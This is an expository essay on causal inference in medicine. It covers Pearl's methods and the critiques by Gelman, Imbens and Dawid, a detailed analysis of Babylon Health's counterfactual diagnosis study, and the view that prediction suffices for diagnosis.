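
Suppose a village clinic wants to use the hospital's results, but only 10% of its patients have severe disease. If this is the only relevant difference, the statistician can keep the hospital's death rates for each group and weight them by the clinic's proportions. With the drug, the clinic should expect 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13% of its patients to die, and without it 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%.

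Pearl's tool for external validity, which he also calls transportability, determines when such a calculation is valid. The researcher marks on the graph each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. The do-calculus then shows whether the old results can be combined with data from the new place to answer the question. If patients at the clinic also take a herbal remedy that interferes with the drug, the death rates within each group may also differ, and reweighting the groups will not correct for this.

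Pearl argues that associations alone can't identify what caused a change in the data, because different mechanisms can produce the same change. More deaths among treated patients might mean that sicker people are coming in or that the drug has stopped working. Prediction models face the same difficulty when a hospital's patients or equipment change.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), disputes the book's claim that such problems would once have appeared hopeless. He points out that statisticians already had several methods for them, including poststratification, the reweighting just done for the clinic. Pearl replies in *More on Gelman’s views of causal inference* (2019) that poststratification is valid only once someone has decided what to stratify on, and that this decision requires a causal structure. Gelman is right that the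 arithmetic is old, but the graph adds a rule for choosing the variables. At the clinic, that choice would go wrong if nobody thought of the herbal remedy.

The same tool deals with selection bias, where the data come from an unrepresentative group. A researcher who included hospital admission as a variable in the graph would see that gallstones and pneumonia will appear related among inpatients.

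### Missing data

Records are often incomplete for reasons connected to the patient's health. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have severe pain and half have mild pain, and doctors order a blood test for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The test would be positive in 60% of patients with severe pain and 10% of those with mild pain. Half of the tests done are positive, although only 35% would be if everyone had one. Averaging the two groups' positive rates with equal weight, because the groups are the same size, recovers the 35%.

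If nurses also forget to record the severity of the pain for a random third of patients, whether a test is missing depends on a value that may itself be missing. Many standard methods do not allow for this. Pearl adds the causes of missingness to the graph, which in this case shows that the answer is still recoverable. The statistician can estimate the share of severe cases from patients whose severity was recorded, estimate the rate of positive tests at each level of severity from patients with both entries, and combine these estimates to get 35% again.

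For some graphs, no method works. If ill patients avoid the test because they fear the result, whether the result is missing depends on the result itself. Without further information, the clinic can't tell how many positive results it is missing.

### Causal discovery

The last tool searches for the graph itself. A program checks which variables are independent of each other, and under what conditions, and keeps the graphs that would produce this pattern. Colliders, the variables that two arrows point into, are the most informative. If two diseases are unrelated in the population but associated among people in hospital, being in hospital is not a cause of either. If infection causes inflammation, which causes fever, the program would be left with three possible graphs even if it could rule out hidden causes.

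The search also assumes faithfulness, which rules out associations that vanish by coincidence. A contraceptive pill can raise the risk of blood clots directly and also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk. If the two effects canceled exactly, the program would wrongly treat the pill as unrelated to clots. Exact cancellation has probability zero under the usual assumptions, but Wang and colleagues point out that near-cancellation can be common, and limited data may not be enough to distinguish the two.

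Pearl mentions two other sources of clues about which variable is the cause and which is the effect. One is the shape of the data. In the linear models that Ibeling and Icard mention, where the noise does not follow a bell curve, an effect is closer to a bell curve than its cause, because sums of independent quantities tend toward that shape. The other is a sudden local change. If a hospital runs out of one drug, whatever changes next is probably an effect of the drug rather than a cause of it.

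Methods based on the shape of the noise have a weakness in medicine, where researchers rarely measure every step between a cause and its effect. Wang and colleagues warn that when the relationships are nonlinear, leaving out a step can violate the methods' assumption, even if that assumption holds for each step separately.

Gelman raises a more basic doubt in a comment under his review. He writes that in the problems he has worked on, "everything is connected to everything else", so there is no sparse structure to discover. If the same is true of a disease, d-separation is also of little use, because there are no missing arrows to test.

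### Where the graph comes from

The tools for confounding, counterfactuals, mediation, external validity and missing data all require someone to supply a graph first. Counterfactuals and mediation need further assumptions. D-separation can expose some errors in a graph, and causal discovery can narrow down the candidates, but neither can usually produce a complete graph from records alone. The results therefore depend heavily on whoever draws the graph.

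The hospital's table shows how heavily the answer depends on the assumed graph. Suppose that doctors had assigned the drug by tossing a coin, and that a nurse had recorded severity the day after treatment instead of the day before. Suppose also that the drug worsened the disease, so that it was severe in 80% of those who took the drug and 20% of the others. Every number in the table would be the same. But the drug would now kill some people by making their disease severe, so adjusting for severity would be a mistake. The raw figures would correctly show that the drug raises the death rate from 26% to 34%. The original graph and this one both have an arrow between every pair of variables, so the engine's fit index would be null for each.

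The nurse's notes would settle this case, since an effect can't come before its cause. Hidden common causes are harder to exclude. Stanford economist Guido Imbens makes this the center of his criticism in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). He recommends *The Book of Why* and thinks graphs are a good way to present assumptions. But he says readers can use the book to answer causal questions only if they already know how the world works. He thinks coming up with the graph is the major challenge, much harder than working out whether an effect is identifiable.

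Imbens illustrates this with a graph that Pearl published in 1995. In it, farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms, which damage crops, and birds affect the number of eelworms. Imbens adds an arrow from birds to crops, because birds may eat seeds, and another from fumigation to birds, because it may change their food supply. He says it is easy to think of reasons to add an arrow but hard to convince an audience that one should be absent. He considers this difficulty worst in the social sciences, where people act deliberately. In medicine, biology rules out some arrows, since a fever can't alter the genes a patient was born with. But which treatment a patient gets depends on the choices of doctors and patients, much as in economics.

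The smoking example has the same problem. Imbens reports that the statistician David Freedman questioned the absence of two arrows, because the gene might affect tar deposits and smoking might cause cancer in other ways. Imbens adds a concern about hazardous working conditions. If any of these objections is correct, the front-door formula does not give the right answer.

Imbens also complains that the main books on causal graphs rely on toy models and contain no substantive empirical studies. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, concedes that there is "much truth" in this. He blames economists for rejecting graphs, and points out that epidemiologists came to use them widely. This may explain why economists have produced few examples, but it doesn't explain why Pearl's own books lack them.

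Imbens and many other economists prefer the potential outcomes framework. It starts from the two outcomes each patient could have, one with treatment and one without, only one of which occurs. Researchers then look for situations where treatment was assigned at random, or nearly so. This has an advantage over drawing a graph from expert opinion, because researchers who run a randomized trial don't have to argue that severity did not influence who got the drug. They assigned the drug at random.

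For ordinary hospital records, the advantage mostly disappears. Researchers who use potential outcomes must then assume ignorability, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the outcomes they would have with or without it. Pearl replies that every method needs causal assumptions and that a graph at least makes them visible. In their 2019 exchange, Gelman agreed with him that data analysis alone can't solve any causal problem. They still disagreed about whether Pearl's way of stating the assumptions was needed.

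Bareinboim and Plečko argue that ignorability is harder to judge than it looks. It can depend on hidden causes that link the recorded characteristics to each other and to the treatment or outcome, and the number of possible arrangements quickly becomes too large to check by eye. As a compromise, they propose a graph with only three blocks: the treatment, the outcome, and all the recorded characteristics together. Adjustment is valid if no hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome, and if hidden causes link the characteristics to at most one of the two. A doctor could judge these conditions without drawing two hundred variables, but the method will reject some cases in which adjustment would have worked.

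The choice between potential outcomes and structural causal models matters less than the argument suggests. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) proves that every potential-outcomes model is either equivalent to a structural causal model or a simplified version of a potential-outcomes model that is. Wang and colleagues recommend using both frameworks. The researcher defines the effect in terms of potential outcomes, uses a graph to state and examine the assumptions, and proves that the effect is identifiable before choosing a statistical method. This makes the assumptions easier to criticize, but the researcher still has to supply them.

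Gelman has since moved closer to Pearl on one point. In *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), he argues that knowing a causal effect is rarely useful without a model of the mechanism, partly because researchers nearly always want to apply the result to other people. His example is a set of equations that predict a drug's concentration over time as it moves between parts of the body. A reader in academic medicine added the example of drugs that lower cholesterol. Trials that recorded only deaths and heart attacks would show that these drugs work on average, but doctors adjust the dose by measuring how far a patient's cholesterol has fallen. Pearl had called an earlier version of Gelman's argument "not only strange, but wrong" in *What statisticians mean by ‘Causal Inference’* (2022). Gelman thinks Pearl misunderstood it. The mechanistic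 models Gelman wants come from pharmacology and are quantitative, so researchers can check far more in them than in a diagram of arrows.

The meaning of a query can be unclear even when the graph is correct. Imbens objects to Pearl's use of do(obesity), because losing weight through diet, exercise or surgery may have different effects on survival. Pearl accepts that they may, but defines do(obesity) as an imaginary intervention that changes obesity and leaves everything else as it is. Imbens does not see why anyone would want to know the effect of something nobody can do. His objection would also apply to a query about removing a disease, since antibiotics and surgery can both cure appendicitis but do different things to the patient. Pearl's definition is more useful for explaining a patient's symptoms than for choosing a treatment.

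When nobody can verify a graph, researchers can at least ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Pearl says this kind of sensitivity analysis can sometimes assess the errors a wrong graph causes. In the hospital's original records, the drug appears to lower the death rate by ten percentage points in each group. An unrecorded trait, such as frailty, might raise the risk of death by 50 points. It would then account for the whole benefit if it were 20 points more common among untreated patients than among treated patients of the same severity. Doctors who had worked on that ward could judge whether they would have missed so large a difference.

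## The view that diagnosis is a counterfactual question

In Pearl's hierarchy, asking what a symptom reveals about a disease is a question of association. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), researchers at the London digital health company Babylon Health, built on his work to argue that a diagnosis has to answer a counterfactual question, which belongs at the top level of the hierarchy. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, they warned that ranking diseases by their posterior probability can lead to poor or even dangerous diagnoses. They wrote a program that ranks diseases by a counterfactual measure and compared it with 44 doctors.

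### Three requirements for a diagnosis

Richens and colleagues define diagnosis as identifying the diseases "most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms", given the patient's medical history. Philosophers of medicine have long described diagnosis similarly, as a search for explanations.

The posterior probability of a disease given a symptom doesn't measure whether curing the disease would remove the symptom. A cure would do so only if the disease was causing the symptom, but the posterior can be high merely because of a confounder, such as a gene that causes both.

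Richens and colleagues' main example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a disease that damages the air sacs of the lungs, is common among elderly smokers, so this patient may well have it. But it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and the researchers think a good doctor would suggest something like angina instead.

They propose three requirements for any score that ranks diseases:

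1. Consistency: the score should be proportional to the posterior, since a disease the patient doesn't have can't be causing anything.
2. Causality: a disease that cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms should score zero.
3. Simplicity: a disease should score higher if it explains more of the symptoms.

The posterior trivially meets the first requirement. It fails the second because emphysema keeps a high posterior in a smoker even if it can't cause any of the symptoms. Richens and colleagues say the posterior also fails the third, because it measures how likely a disease is to be present, not how much of the illness the disease accounts for.

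The definition fits patients who arrive with a complaint. It fits screening less well, because there doctors look for disease in people who feel well, although one could treat a shadow on a scan as the symptom to explain.

### Noisy-OR networks

Richens and colleagues needed a structural causal model of hundreds of diseases to calculate such a score. They started from a Bayesian network with three layers, in which risk factors such as smoking point to diseases, and diseases point to symptoms. Each variable is either present or absent. Many older diagnostic networks had only diseases and symptoms. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier Babylon study for the risk-factor layer, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*.

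The network combines causes by a rule called noisy-OR. A symptom appears if at least one of its causes produces it, but each cause can fail at random to do so. A disease's chance of failing to produce a given symptom does not depend on which other diseases the patient has. One extra cause, called the leak, stands for all causes outside the network.

Suppose angina fails to cause chest pain in 40% of the people who have it, and other causes fail to produce pain in 90% of people. Someone with angina then has no pain with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and pain with probability 0.64.

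This rule greatly reduces the number of probabilities a network requires. If ten diseases can cause a symptom, an unrestricted network requires a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of diseases. A noisy-OR network requires only eleven numbers, one for each disease and one for the leak, which is few enough for doctors to estimate.

Noisy-OR also supplies the equations that counterfactuals require. In effect, each patient has a hidden switch for every pair of disease and symptom, which determines whether the disease, if present, would produce the symptom. These switches are the noise terms of a structural causal model.

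### Emphysema against angina

Some invented numbers show how the scores work. Take 1,000 elderly smokers, of whom 300 have emphysema and 50 have angina, independently of each other. In this model emphysema cannot cause chest pain. Angina causes it in 60% of the people who have it, and other causes produce it in 10% of everyone. The patients with chest pain are then:

| What is causing the pain | Patients |
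|---|---|
| Angina alone | 27 |
| Angina and another cause, either of which would be enough | 3 |
| Another cause alone, in a patient who also has angina | 2 |
| Another cause, in a patient without angina | 95 |
| Total | 127 |

Of these 127 patients, 32 have angina, so the posterior probability of angina is 0.25. Emphysema is as common among the 127 as among the other smokers, so its posterior probability is 0.30. A program that ranks diseases by posterior probability therefore puts emphysema first.

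The first of the two counterfactual scores is expected disablement, the expected number of present symptoms that would disappear if the disease were cured. For a single symptom, this is the probability that it would disappear. Curing angina would end the pain in 27 of the 127 patients, so angina scores 0.21. Emphysema scores 0 because curing it would end the pain in none of them, which reverses the earlier order and puts angina above emphysema.

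The second score, expected sufficiency, is the number of present symptoms expected to remain if every cause except this disease were removed. For angina this includes the three patients with two active causes, so the score is 30/127, or 0.24. For emphysema it is again 0.

The two scores differ most when causes overlap. If a patient has two infections that would each cause a fever alone, curing one leaves the fever. Each infection has an expected disablement of 0 but an expected sufficiency of 1. If a symptom appears only when two diseases are both present, each disease has an expected disablement of 1 and an expected sufficiency of 0. Noisy-OR rules out this second case, and Richens and colleagues recommend expected disablement for models that allow it.

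Two simpler methods would also have put angina first. A program could rank diseases by how much the findings raise their probability. The chest pain raised the probability of angina from 0.05 to 0.25 but left emphysema at 0.30. Or the program could rank by the posterior after excluding every disease with no path of arrows to a present symptom. This requires a causal graph but no counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues report accuracy only for the posterior and their two scores, so their experiment can't show whether counterfactuals are needed or whether the causal graph alone is enough.

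Neither disease is the most likely explanation here, because something else is the sole cause of the pain in 97 of the 127 patients. A ranking of named diseases doesn't show this.

### Twin networks

In a network with hundreds of diseases, nobody can list the patients as in the table. Abduction, the first step in computing a counterfactual, is also impractical because a large network has too many combinations of switches.

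Richens and colleagues instead use a twin network, a method that Alexander Balke and Pearl published in 1994. It joins two copies of the model, one for the actual patient and one for an imaginary patient whose angina has been cured. Both copies have the same hidden switches. The program enters the findings in the first copy and sets angina to "absent" in the second. It then uses an ordinary probability calculation on this larger network to find how likely the second patient is to have no pain, given that the first has pain.

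Curing angina doesn't change the patient's smoking or any other disease, so the copies can share those parts of the network. The larger network can be less than twice the size of the original because the program duplicates only angina and the symptoms it can cause.

For noisy-OR networks, Richens and colleagues also derive a formula that gives each score directly. It adds up one term for every subset of the present symptoms, so the number of terms doubles with each extra symptom and reaches 1,024 for ten. With one symptom, expected disablement reduces to:

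P(angina and no pain) × (1/λ − 1) / P(pain)

Here λ is the probability that angina fails to cause pain. In the example, the formula gives 0.018 × (1/0.4 − 1) / 0.127 = 0.21, as before. It uses only ordinary probabilities and numbers already in the network, so a hospital with a noisy-OR network could adopt the new ranking without rebuilding the network.

When a patient has several symptoms, a disease's score can exceed 1 because it is an expected number of symptoms. Suppose a patient has three symptoms. Disease X has a posterior of 0.5 and explains one of them, while disease Y has a posterior of 0.3 and explains all three. If each disease, when present, has a 90% chance of being necessary for each symptom it explains, X scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Y scores 0.3 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.81. Y ranks first, even though X is more likely to be present and more likely to be causing at least one of the symptoms.

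This preference for Y comes from the simplicity requirement, which does not follow from the definition of diagnosis. One could instead rank diseases by the probability that they are causing at least one symptom. Fitting three symptoms already raises Y's posterior, because Bayes' rule favors diseases that make the findings likely, and the new scores in effect count that fit again. Counting it twice may be good practice if doctors want a single explanation for a whole illness, but results would have to justify it.

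### The test on 1,671 written cases

The test used 1,671 vignettes covering more than 350 illnesses. According to HTN's *Babylon publishes research report on AI in primary care*, more than 20 Babylon general practitioners wrote the vignettes, and the 44 doctors in the comparison were also Babylon general practitioners. One doctor wrote each vignette, and several others checked that it was realistic. Richens and colleagues state that the doctors who wrote the vignettes worked independently of the assumptions in the network.

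The program ranked the diseases for each case twice, once by the posterior and once by expected sufficiency. It used the same network both times, so any difference in accuracy came from the ranking method. Expected disablement gave almost the same results as expected sufficiency.

The true disease came first in 50.9% of cases with the posterior ranking and 53.4% with the counterfactual ranking, a gain of only 2.5 percentage points. The gap was wider when more of the list was counted. The true disease was among the first three in 73.5% of cases with the posterior ranking and 78.5% with the counterfactual ranking, and among the first five in 82.3% and 87.0%. The counterfactual ranking left it out of the first ten about 30% less often. So the posterior ranking was nearly as good at choosing the first disease on the list but worse at choosing the next few, which doctors also need when deciding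 what to test for.

The two methods put the true disease in exactly the same position in 73% of cases. Where they differed, the counterfactual ranking was nearly always better, especially for rare diseases:

| True disease | Cases | Counterfactual ranking placed it higher | Posterior placed it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 20 (15%) | 2 |
| Common | 413 | 80 (19%) | 7 |
| Uncommon | 546 | 135 (25%) | 9 |
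| Rare | 353 | 103 (29%) | 9 |
| Very rare | 210 | 69 (33%) | 4 |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 5 (28%) | 0 |

In the comparison with doctors, each doctor diagnosed at least 50 cases, and 159 on average. They could list as many diseases as they liked for each case, and averaged 2.58. The program then produced a list of the same length for each case, and a list was correct if it included the true disease. On average, the doctors' lists were correct 71.40% of the time, compared with 72.52% for the posterior ranking and 77.26% for the counterfactual ranking. The doctors had a small advantage because they also had free-text notes that the program did not receive.

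Richens and colleagues write that the counterfactual program scored higher than 32 doctors, tied with one and scored lower than 12. That adds up to 45 doctors, but there were only 44. In their table of results, the program did at least as well as 33 doctors, and 12 doctors did at least as well as the program. Both counts include the tie, so the program must have beaten 32 doctors and lost to 11. Pearson gives the figure of 11 in a trade press report, *‘Imaginative AI’ a strong diagnostic performer vs. doctors*, and it fits the claim that the program placed in the top 25% of the doctors.

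The journal has published two corrections, but neither fixes the count. The *Publisher Correction* (2020) covers the publication date and the removal of proprietary information from the data file. The *Author Correction* (2021) corrects the table of rare and common diseases and adds notice that data and code are being released. It also changes the competing interests statement, which originally declared none, to state that all three authors worked for Babylon.

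Many of the comparisons with individual doctors were close. At 95% confidence, the counterfactual program did at least as well as 20 of the doctors, and four doctors did at least as well as the program. At the same confidence level, the program that used posterior probabilities did at least as well as nine doctors, and eight doctors did at least as well as that program.

### What the gain is evidence for

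Doctors and epidemiologists built the network in this study, and no program learned any causes from data, despite the words "causal machine learning" in the title. The frequencies of diseases and risk factors came from epidemiological data, and the chance that each disease causes each symptom came from medical sources and doctors' judgments. This fits Pearl's argument, since the causal information came from outside the data. But the method that did worse used posterior probabilities from the same network. Richens and colleagues did not test a neural network trained on patient records, so the result only weakly supports their broader conclusion that machine learning without causal reasoning will struggle to surpass human experts in some domains.

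If the patients came from exactly the population that the network describes, and a program earned a point for each disease on its list that the patient really had, no ranking could do better on average than ranking by the posterior. This is because a disease's posterior is the probability that listing it earns a point. The counterfactual ranking did better, so the test must have differed from these conditions in some way.

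One difference is that each vignette presents a typical patient with one disease, and only that disease is marked correct. A program that named emphysema for the elderly smoker would get no credit, even if such patients often have it. Richens and colleagues would say this is right, because emphysema is not the diagnosis. But then the marking assumes their definition of diagnosis, so a good score can't be independent evidence for that definition.

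The single-disease format may also favor the simplicity requirement. If a doctor writes a case to illustrate one disease, that disease will usually explain most of the symptoms, which gives an advantage to a score that counts explained symptoms. Many real patients, especially elderly ones, have several diseases at once, and only one of these may be causing the symptom that brought them in.

The vignettes also include far more rare diseases than a general practitioner would see, with rare, very rare and extremely rare diseases making up 35% of the cases. The posterior gives heavy weight to how common a disease is, which is sensible in a clinic but lowers accuracy on a test like this. The counterfactual scores start from the same posterior but push down common diseases that explain few of the symptoms. The case mix can't fully explain the gain, because the counterfactual ranking was also better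 for very common diseases, by 20 cases to two. In an ordinary clinic, the gain would probably be closer to the figures for common diseases than to the overall average.

Finally, the network's probabilities may be wrong, and the counterfactual scores may happen to be less sensitive to the errors. The published results don't separate these explanations. Testing the program on real patients whose diseases doctors later established by other means could do so. Richens and colleagues chose vignettes because hospital records often contain wrong diagnoses, which is a reasonable worry. Each vignette had a known right answer, but a doctor had decided it before writing the symptoms.

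The experiment does support the narrower claim that, given an expert's causal network and a patient with a complaint, ranking diseases by what they would explain produces a better list of candidate explanations than ranking them by how likely they are to be present. The counterfactual ranking takes little extra work, and it did at least as well as ranking by posterior probability in all 44 sets of cases.

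### Dawid's objection

Twenty years earlier, in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the British statistician Philip Dawid (2000) had pointed out the more basic problem that nobody can observe a counterfactual. He argued that researchers therefore can't check their assumptions about counterfactuals against data, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

Dawid objected mainly to using counterfactuals to predict what a treatment will do, which he thought unnecessary and potentially misleading. A doctor can compare the probable outcomes of treating and not treating, and choose the better option. Dawid developed this approach further in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014).

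Dawid distinguishes questions about the effects of causes ("Will aspirin help my headache?") from questions about the causes of effects ("My headache has gone. Was it the aspirin?"), and he accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to the second kind. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) still treats the two as distinct problem areas. Diagnosis, as Richens and colleagues define it, is a question of the second kind, such as whether angina is causing this patient's pain. Dawid's objection therefore does not make expected disablement meaningless, but it does raise the question of how far the score depends on assumptions that no data could test.

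Parts of noisy-OR can be tested against hospital records. If one disease fails to cause a symptom in 40% of patients and another in 50%, the rule implies that 20% of patients with both diseases will lack the symptom, ignoring other causes. *Counterfactual diagnosis*, a 2019 preprint by Richens and colleagues, acknowledges that diseases probably interact in ways the rule leaves out, but treats the rule as a good approximation.

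Doctors cannot tell from records what would have happened to each patient without the disease. Noisy-OR assumes that a disease never prevents a symptom. In the example, 32 patients have both angina and chest pain, and five of the 50 patients with angina would have had pain without it. Under noisy-OR, those five are all among the 32, so curing angina would end the pain in the other 27. If angina could suppress pain from other causes, the five might all be among the patients who have no pain now, and curing angina would end the pain in all 32. The score for angina could therefore be anything from 0.21 to 0.25, a range so narrow that it would rarely matter.

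For emphysema the range is much wider. Pain is equally common with and without it, either because emphysema has no effect on anyone's pain or because it causes pain in some smokers and prevents it in an equal number of others. In the second case, its expected disablement could be as high as 0.30, which would put it back above angina. Even a trial that could give people emphysema at random would not show which explanation is true, for the same reason as in the trial of the drug for the deadly disease.

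Medical knowledge rules out the idea that emphysema protects some smokers from chest pain, which is why the network has no arrow from emphysema to chest pain. Dawid is right that the figure of 0 rests on an assumption, but the assumption is safe here. It would be less safe for a disease whose mechanism doctors understand poorly.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied to Dawid that some assumptions about counterfactuals can be tested. For example, researchers can sometimes refute the assumption that a treatment never has the opposite of its intended effect by comparing a trial with ordinary records. Pearl also argued that if a conclusion has practical consequences, those consequences provide a test of the assumptions behind it, and if it has none, wrong assumptions do no harm.

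The dilemma leaves out some cases. When a court decides whether a drug killed a patient, the verdict has large practical consequences, but later events may never show whether it was correct.

Pearl's answer about the aspirin is more persuasive. He interprets "It was the aspirin" as a prediction that someone whose headache went away after taking aspirin is more likely than average to benefit from it next time. Researchers could check this by following people through many headaches, provided the people don't change much in between. The method would work for migraine or recurrent chest pain, but not for an illness that a patient has only once.

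A doctor can often also test a diagnosis by treating the disease. Richens and colleagues say expected disablement reflects how likely it is that treating the disease alone will relieve the symptoms. On this reading, it is a forecast of whether treatment will relieve the symptoms of patients with certain findings. If doctors treated angina in a hundred such patients and the pain went away in only five, the score of 0.21 would look much too high. The test is imperfect because a treatment may have effects besides removing the disease, and pain can go away by itself.

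If the score is a forecast about treatment, however, it answers an intervention question, at level 2 of Pearl's hierarchy. A large enough trial could then estimate it without counterfactuals, which would fit Dawid's view and weaken the claim that diagnosis is fundamentally counterfactual. Pearl's response to this kind of argument is mainly practical. He notes that decisions usually start from observations that the decision could change, such as a patient's symptoms. Without counterfactuals, researchers would need detailed data over time for every set of observations a doctor might encounter. With hundreds of diseases and symptoms, nobody will ever run that many trials. A structural causal model gives an answer for any combination, but it relies on assumptions such as noisy-OR.

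The counterfactual question also applies when no treatment can help the patient, or when the patient has already recovered or died. A pathologist, for example, looks for the cause of a death without forecasting anything.

### Babylon Health and later work

Babylon Health collapsed in August 2023, and another digital health company, eMed, bought its British business. Babylon never used the network from the study for patients, so neither the company's years of operation nor its collapse is evidence of whether the counterfactual method works in practice.

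Outsiders can check only part of the study. According to the notes released with the code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the supplied networks are random, not the one that doctors built. The published figures come from stored results. Babylon also removed the names of the diseases and symptoms from the released vignettes. A researcher can therefore recalculate the accuracy figures, or try the method on a different network, but can't run the original cases through the original network. In late 2024 the notes still included a promise of a later release that would allow this. The *Author Correction* offered accredited researchers access to the full cases through a Babylon committee and on Babylon's own computer system, so access depended on the company's survival.

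*Systematic review*, a 2023 review of machine learning for Alzheimer's disease, criticizes associative methods on the same grounds. It cites the Babylon study as evidence that counterfactual diagnosis can be highly accurate, without mentioning that the study used written cases and a hand-built network.

Some later work uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. *Robust multi-task feature selection with counterfactual explanation for schizophrenia identification* (2025) cites the Babylon study but explains a model's output by finding which changes to its inputs would alter it. Its example is a bank that rejects a loan application but would have approved it if the applicant's credit score had been 700 instead of 600. For a diagnostic model, the equivalent would be finding that a different brain scan would have changed the model's answer. That would be a fact about the model, true even if the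 model had learned nothing about what causes the disease.

A closer successor is *Electronic medical record-based causal network modeling for acute myocardial infarction diagnosis* (2026), which presents a causal network for diagnosing heart attacks in the emergency department. The network was built from real patient records, using software that includes programs for causal discovery. The processed data, the network and the code have been released, so other researchers can examine the network itself, which they could not do with Babylon's. Because its arrows were learned from records, the network is subject to the limits of causal discovery.

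## The view that prediction is enough for diagnosis

A network built from hospital records to diagnose heart attacks may well have some arrows pointing the wrong way. That may not matter if the emergency department only wants to know which patients are having a heart attack.

Pearl's argument about the limits of association depends on two mechanisms that produce the same records but give different answers to a question. No such pair exists for a plain diagnostic question, because the frequencies alone determine P(disease | findings), and every mechanism that fits them gives the same posterior. In the earlier example of infection and fever, the two models predict different effects of infecting someone, but both give a patient with a fever a 0.82 chance of having an infection. Pearl puts such diagnostic questions at level 1 and notes that Bayesian networks and neural networks can compute these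 probabilities efficiently in large systems.

The posterior is also the best guide to which disease a patient has, because choosing the most probable disease is right at least as often as any other rule that uses the same findings. Knowledge of causes may still help to estimate the posterior when records are scarce, as with the noisy-OR rule. Once the doctor has an accurate posterior, the causal model adds no information about which disease is present.

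This holds on two conditions. The first is that the label is accurate and records what the doctor wants to know. Richens and colleagues would object that the doctor wants to know which disease is causing the pain. A developer could meet much of this objection by having doctors record, for each past patient, whether angina turned out to explain the pain, instead of whether the patient had angina. A program trained on those labels would estimate the probability that angina explains a new patient's pain, and emphysema would no longer come first for the elderly smoker. The program would not need causal knowledge, although the doctors who labeled the cases would.

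The second condition is a stable setting. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) defines the target of prediction by the population where people will use the program, which may differ from the population in the records. Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*, mention a Google program that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina and performed poorly in badly lit clinics in Thailand. Programs that read X-rays can instead fail in a new hospital because they rely on shortcuts. Someone who thinks prediction is enough could reply that a clinic can find such failures by comparing the program's answers with confirmed diagnoses, and then retrain the program.

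### Three tasks for the same records

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide the work that people do with data into three tasks:

- **Description** summarizes the data. An example is the proportion of people in a health database who have diabetes.
- **Prediction** uses some features of the world to estimate others, such as the probability that a woman of a certain age and blood pressure will have a stroke next year.
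- **Causal inference** estimates what would happen under different courses of action, such as whether starting a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, would reduce that woman's risk of stroke.

They also call the third task "counterfactual prediction", but they use "counterfactual" more broadly than Pearl does, since the question about statins belongs at level 2 of his hierarchy.

Hernán and his co-authors count diagnosis from images as prediction. Their example is Google's program for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, which learned from more than 120,000 images that 54 ophthalmologists had classified. The program maps an image to a diagnosis without estimating what would happen if a surgeon operated on the eye. To automate such a task, a developer needs a large set of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that relates them, and a measure of its performance.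 Experts have to choose the inputs and outputs and find suitable data, but Hernán and his co-authors say the algorithm needs no more expert knowledge after that.

Causal inference needs experts again at the analysis stage, as their example of infant deaths shows. Low birthweight is strongly associated with death in infancy, so a program that predicts deaths should use it. A researcher who wants to know whether smoking in pregnancy causes infant deaths should not adjust for birthweight, because smoking lowers it. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others. One likely reason is that low birthweight in non-smokers' babies more often comes from something worse, such as a birth defect. A program would therefore be correct to predict a lower risk for the smoker's baby, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that smoking protects small babies.

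Predictions are also easier to check than causal estimates. At Harvard Medical School, students on a course that follows this classification compete to build the best predictive model, and the winner can be determined from the data. The course has no such contest for causal estimates, because there is often no way to tell from the data which team came closest to the truth. This is a strong practical reason to treat diagnosis as prediction where possible. A hospital can compare a program's diagnoses with later biopsies, whereas Babylon's test of counterfactual ranking relied on written cases.

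Hernán and colleagues think medicine needs more than prediction. They write that mapping inputs to outputs "barely qualifies as intelligence", and that a prediction can show doctors that they need to make a decision but can't help them make it.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that some decisions require only prediction. They compare two people making decisions about rain. An official facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to take an umbrella. This person already knows what umbrellas do and only needs to know how likely rain is.

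They express the difference in an equation. Let X₀ be the action, Y the uncertain state of the world, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct value. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The second term is the action's value through its effect on Y, and estimating that effect requires causal inference. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so its second term is zero. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so its first term is zero.

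Kleinberg and colleagues' medical example is hip and knee replacement among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. The operation relieves pain for years, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year has suffered for little benefit. The researchers took 98,090 patients who had one of these operations in 2010 and trained a program on two-thirds of them to predict who would die, using 3,305 features of their earlier insurance claims. Of all the patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Of the 1% whom the program rated most at risk, 43.5% did, according to the table of results. The text gives 56%, but 43.5% fits better with the statement that this group accounted for a tenth of all such deaths.

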